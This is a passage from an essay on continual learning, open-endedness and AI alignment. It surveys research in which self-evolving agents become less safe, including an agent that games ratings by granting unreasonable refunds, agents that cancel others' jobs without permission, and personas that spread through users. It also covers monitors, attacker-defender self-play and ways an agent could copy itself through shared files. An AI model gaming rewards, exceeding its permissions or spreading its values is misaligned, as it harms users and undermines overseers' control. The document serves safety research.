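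*TerraLingua* concludes that culture accumulates when agents face pressure to survive, have limited information to process, and share a lasting record. The evidence is strongest for the shared record, because one version removed only that. Scarcity's role is less clear, because the version with plentiful food also gave agents a longer memory. In that version, the longest chains of notes averaged 102 links, compared with 175 in the standard version, but populations lasted only a quarter as long. A longer memory reduced survival even when food was scarce. The paper attributes this to the extra load on the model, which a stronger model might handle better.

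Another language model compared each note with all earlier ones and, in the standard version, rated only about 0.4% as having medium or high novelty. The agents' model had also learned about protocols and manifestos from human writing, so a note could be new to the simulated society without being a new idea.

The experiment also had no lone agent that could read its own old notes, so it shows that a lasting record helps, but not that the record has to come from others.

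### From populations to a single learner

An evolving population can keep an old skill in one lineage while another lineage acquires a new one. A neural network stores both skills in the same parameters, so learning the new one may overwrite the old. The Avida result depended on this kind of diversity, since it disappeared when the researchers kept only one host and one parasite at each stage. The result is therefore a better guide to training a league of agents than to training one agent against one rival.

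Evolution also involves a huge number of attempts. Each *E. coli* population grows by about 500 million cells a day, or more than 5 trillion over 75,000 generations. A process that can continue through so many failures may find improvements in an environment where a single learner would get no reward and stop.

Populations and neural networks can also differ in how easily they keep changing. In Avida, mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in those that had evolved without them. By contrast, Dohare and colleagues found that neural networks lost the ability to learn as training went on.

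The experimental design carries over most directly. Researchers who have frozen a language model's question writer could add a replay, in which a new solver receives the questions the writer produced for an earlier solver, in the same order. If the new solver improved as much as one with a live question writer, a recorded sequence of tasks would be enough, and no other agent would have to learn while the solver trained.

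## What the source of novelty means for alignment

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set, including in situations nobody foresaw. Developers mostly work on this before release. They choose the data and rewards that shape the system, test how it behaves, and then largely stop changing it. A system that kept learning after release would keep changing after those tests, in ways that depended on what it learned from. The claim that other learning agents are the only source of open-ended novelty therefore seems to matter for safety as well as progress.

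### From novelty to a system's values

If only other learners could supply open-ended novelty, one could argue as follows:

1. Useful AI systems will keep learning after deployment.
2. To keep learning, they need an unending supply of novelty.
3. Only other learning agents can supply it.
4. The pressure on a system's values will therefore come from agents that its developers do not control.
5. Checks before release therefore can't ensure that the system stays aligned.

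Useful systems will probably keep learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats the memory files that coding agents already share as an early example of continual learning. It also considers a future in which companies keep their strongest continual learners in-house and release only tested, fixed snapshots. The companies would then still be using systems that learn, even though their customers would not.

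An agent can keep learning without unending novelty. One that moves between the same ten grid worlds may have to keep adjusting forever, and an office assistant can keep adapting to new colleagues and a changing calendar without facing a new kind of challenge. A system's values might also change after a single bad experience, long before novelty ran out.

Even if only other learners could supply novelty, which remains unproven, it would not follow that training needs agents outside the developer's control. AlphaZero learned by playing against a copy of itself, and DeepMind could stop both at any time.

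Even so, the conclusion partly holds without that premise. When a system learns from whatever it encounters in use, its developers no longer choose the data, which might come from a rival agent, a customer's ratings or a web page that nobody has edited for years. Tests before release can't fully cover the effects of data that nobody has seen yet. The remaining argument is weaker in one respect, because developers can still decide whether the system learns from such data and how much it may change.

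### How values could change after release

The LessWrong post describes three ways in which continued learning could change a system's goals. Its account is mostly a forecast because today's language models learn little after deployment.

The first is that developers lose control over how a model generalises from its training. Before release, a company can remove tasks that teach bad habits and add examples of good conduct. Narrow training can have wide effects. In a known case called emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated areas. Learning in deployment is like another phase of training whose only aim is to do well at the job, and some jobs reward bad behaviour. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people who sell or negotiate often get better at manipulating others.

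Reflection could also change an agent's goals. The researcher Richard Ngo calls it "value systematization" when an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Utilitarians, for example, begin with ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare. The result may be admirable, such as concern for animals, or monstrous, such as a plan to end suffering by killing everyone.

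An agent might begin to reflect in this way if its goals of being helpful and harmless conflict, if it faces a situation in which nobody knows what people would want, or if its understanding of the world changes. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, concluded that no sharp boundary separates one's future self from other people, and then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to theirs. A continual learner could keep such conclusions, which a model without memory loses when the conversation ends.

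Researchers disagree about how likely this is. An agent might reflect only on how to reach its goals, never on the goals themselves. According to the post, even a purely practical agent would have the habit of questioning goals, because planning sometimes means asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing. The post also acknowledges that this habit might not extend to the agent's highest aims. If it did, the agent's values could change through its own thinking, without any other learner.

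Values could also spread between instances (separate running copies of a model) that share a memory or learn from one another's output. Alex Mallen, whose argument the post adopts, expects some values to spread more readily than others. An instance that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that desire on, unlike one that only wants to finish its task. Something similar already happens through people. Adele Lopez has documented chatbot personas that persuade users to post text online that helps others call up the same persona.

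Shared memory is the mechanism closest to the original argument, because the pressure comes from other learners. But these learners are copies of one system, and whoever runs the shared memory can disconnect it. The mechanisms could also combine if an agent picked up a bad goal at work, turned it into a general principle through reflection, and then passed it on through shared memory.

Safety test results would also become less reliable the longer an agent is deployed. Automated tools can now put a model through thousands of scenarios before release, but after months of work, an agent's memory would hold long chains of connected events that are hard to reproduce in advance. Testers could write an artificial memory of the same size, but probably not one whose events are causally connected in the same way. Testing the agent regularly during deployment would be more realistic but expensive.

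Developers would also be less able to rely on filtering dangerous information out of the training text, because the agent might learn it later. A malicious user could supply the information one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole dataset submitted at once.

### Drift that researchers have measured

Experiments on systems that learn from their own experience have already found changes of this kind. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested models trained with Absolute Zero, the method in which a model sets its own coding tasks. All of them became less safe on standard tests. When the researchers repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, although the tasks contained nothing openly harmful.

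The Absolute Zero models started as base models or coding models. A 70-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions also became less safe after a different form of self-training.

Agents can become less safe without any change to their parameters. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent fix software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%, and produced working harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

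In another test, a customer service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly got worse. The logs showed that shortly before the decline, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then begun to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The test is small, with only ten questions at each check, but it shows how one incident can change an agent's behaviour.

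The notes might have done harm just by making the prompt longer, since length itself can affect how a model behaves. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents carried out harmless tasks, saved notes on what they learned, and looked up the relevant ones when they faced a new task. For comparison, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often each agent complied with harmful requests in a web-browsing test.

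| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore caused most of the change. Zhao and colleagues explain that the notes describe how to complete tasks but not when to stop, so they make an agent more likely to act. Giving an agent more notes made it less safe, even though each note was harmless. When the agents also kept notes about requests they had refused, they complied with fewer harmful requests but began to refuse harmless ones.

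*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. After updating themselves, the assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while matched assistants that had not updated failed none. This comparison greatly exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for tests that the unchanged assistants would pass. Across all the candidate tests they tried, the updated assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). Even this gap may be too large, since the researchers were looking for cases where only the updated assistant failed.

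The updates did make the assistants more useful. Updated assistants completed 47.2% of the final test tasks, compared with 35.7% without updates. Failures were most common when assistants had changed their tools. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have done so by default.

Training that developers fully control can also change a model's behavior. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of alignment before and after models adapted to new tasks. Training on example answers caused the largest changes, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards caused much smaller ones.

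None of these experiments included a rival that learned alongside the system. An agent's safety can therefore decline as it learns from ordinary work or from problems it sets itself, whether or not other learners are the only source of lasting novelty.

### Remedies and benefits

The LessWrong post recommends that updates be bounded and readable. A bounded update can't take a system far from the version its developers tested, and a readable one consists of text that people can inspect, edit and delete.

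The experiments give this advice some support. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, agents without the notes behaved much as they had before, so deleting the notes should undo most of the damage. Changes to parameters were harder to reverse. Shao and colleagues gave one of the Absolute Zero models brief safety training, which raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

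Readable memory doesn't prevent drift, however. The harmful notes were all in plain text, but a person reading them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Storing knowledge in ordinary files could also let an agent copy itself by copying those files, without stealing the model's parameters.

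The post also proposes repeated character training, which teaches a model to keep a stable set of traits and values. If a system's parameters changed during use, its developer could give it a little of this training every day before putting it back to work. The closest experiment above is the safety training that Shao and colleagues tried, but they applied it once, after the damage. More frequent training might work better because each correction would have less to undo.

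Monitoring is another option. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before its answer goes out. In a test on one model, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from changed tools, where an agent's reasoning can look harmless even though the tool it calls causes harm.

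Continual learning could also make alignment easier. If an agent's memories were readable, monitors could check them in addition to its reasoning and actions. Developers who saw a system misbehave could retrain it at once, and an honest agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better. The post cautions that a method that works well for teaching new skills may work less well for teaching good conduct.

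### Who controls the source

Developers have different amounts of control over the sources from which a system might learn.

| Source | Who sets the pressure | What developers can inspect beforehand | What developers can pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated environments | Developers | Tasks and rewards | The tasks and the learner |
| Problems the model sets itself | Developers choose the reward rule and the checker; the model chooses the problems | The rule and the checker | Both roles |
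| Opponents in the developer's own training | Developers choose the game and the scoring; opponents choose their strategies | The game and the scoring | Either side |
| Users and outside agents | People and organisations with their own aims | Very little | Only their own system's learning |

For alignment, whether the developer owns the source of novelty matters more than whether that source is a learner. Two of these sources involve other learners, but they give developers very different amounts of control. A company that trains its own opponents is much closer in this respect to one that writes its own tasks than to one whose system learns from strangers.

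Inspecting tasks beforehand also gives less protection than one might expect, because harmless tasks made agents less safe in several of the experiments. Being able to pause learning is more useful, since developers can then test the system and return to an earlier version if it has got worse. But pausing puts the system at a disadvantage against outsiders who want it to misbehave, because they keep learning while it does not.

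### Opponents that make a system safer

Some researchers have therefore given language models an opponent that learns. Companies usually make models safer by first collecting prompts that produce harmful answers and then training the model to resist them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead train an attacker and a defender together, with one model playing both roles. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defender's safeguards, the defender answers it, and a separate judge model scores the result.

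Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of those. Without this rule, the defender could win every time by refusing everything.

The researchers prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the game. Let $r$ be the judge's score for an answer, where a negative score means that the answer is unsafe and a plain refusal scores 0. The defender tries to raise $r$ and the attacker tries to lower it. If the two reach a Nash equilibrium, then every possible prompt $y$ satisfies

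$$r(y, \text{defender's answer to } y) \ge 0$$

The defender can score 0 by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If any prompt led to an answer that scored below 0, the attacker could do better by sending that prompt every time, so the two would not be at equilibrium.

The guarantee covers only what the judge classifies as safe, and real training may never reach an equilibrium. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also disputes the assumption that one side's gain is always the other's loss, and trains the attacker and defender as separate models with their own objectives.

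In practice, self-play helped considerably but did not make the models secure. Liu and colleagues tested four models that their developers had already trained for safety. Across nine measures of resistance to harmful requests, the average relative improvement ranged from 33% to 45%. On one difficult set of disguised requests, a model with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers 37% of the time after self-play, down from 74%, while a version trained against a fixed set of attacks did so 51% of the time. Against a separate system that plans its attacks over several messages, the self-play model still failed 66% of the time, down from 76%.

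The study also trained the attacker against a fixed defender, and 86% of its attacks came to use a single tactic. When the defender learned too, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. A learning opponent therefore kept the attacks more varied, which supports the weak form of the claim in this setting. But Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, found that attacks tended to become less varied even though the defender grew safer. They trained the two sides in turns, freezing one while the other learned.

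Pressure from another learner made the system safer, which is the opposite of what the argument about novelty and values predicts. But in all of these experiments, the researchers chose the opponent, the judge and when to stop. With a poor judge, the same method could just as easily train a model to give answers that the judge wrongly approves. Liu and colleagues checked for this by using other judges in their tests, and the improvement remained.

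### Conduct in groups

Outside agents are harder to manage because there may be no one in charge of the whole group. Two recent studies test how language models behave in groups, but not how they learn, because the agents' parameters stay fixed throughout.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this scenario if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. The two goals conflict. The test group had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

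The programs that teams wrote caught fewer cases than those that single agents wrote. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. But more capable models didn't generally have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, 3 points. A developer could not have predicted either result by testing the model alone.

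Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent kept to its own part of the work, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and fix it. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving every agent a written safety specification largely closed the gap on both tasks for most models. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

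Those teams shared a goal, but in *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve. In one of their four settings, agents serving different researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5, while separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%.

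With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16. Agents based on some other models often cancelled or shrank one another's jobs without permission. Adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value solved the problem for groups of 4 and 8, but Paliskara and colleagues warn that groups that form on their own may have no lead.

These results add a separate reason to doubt pre-release tests, because an agent's behavior can depend on who else is present, even if it learns nothing from them. If agents also learned from these encounters, a habit of leaving problems to others might become permanent, but neither study tests this.

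### Whether open-ended systems can be made safe

Researchers were debating the safety of open-ended systems before language models could act as agents. In 2020, *Open questions in creating safe open-ended AI*, by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, described a tension between control and creativity. People want an open-ended system because it will produce things they did not think of, which also means they can't check those things in advance.

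Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness as a combination of novelty and learnability. They argue that AI can't become superhuman without open-endedness, and they call open-ended models a safety-critical area of research. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, by Sheth and colleagues, concludes that the safety work has to come before deployment. Together, these positions imply that developers should not deploy superhuman systems until they have solved the open safety problems.

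Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness suggests why tests before release would not be enough. Suppose a safety team studies a system's behaviour until its release and then stops. If the behaviour is open-ended by this definition, it will keep getting harder for that team to predict, whereas a team that kept watching would predict it better. So monitoring has to continue for as long as the system runs, wherever its novelty comes from.

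This reasoning applies only to the behaviour that the team is trying to predict. A system could be open-ended in one respect and predictable in another. AlphaGo kept finding moves that surprised experts, but it could only place stones on a board. A theorem prover whose only output is a proof for Lean to check would be similarly limited. People could let such a system learn indefinitely and still know what kinds of action it might take.

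The disagreement therefore depends on whether developers can separate what a system discovers from how it treats people. This is much harder for an agent that handles email, money and software, because its discoveries are often new ways of acting. For example, when the assistant wrote a tool without default privacy protection, it learned something useful and became less safe in the same step.
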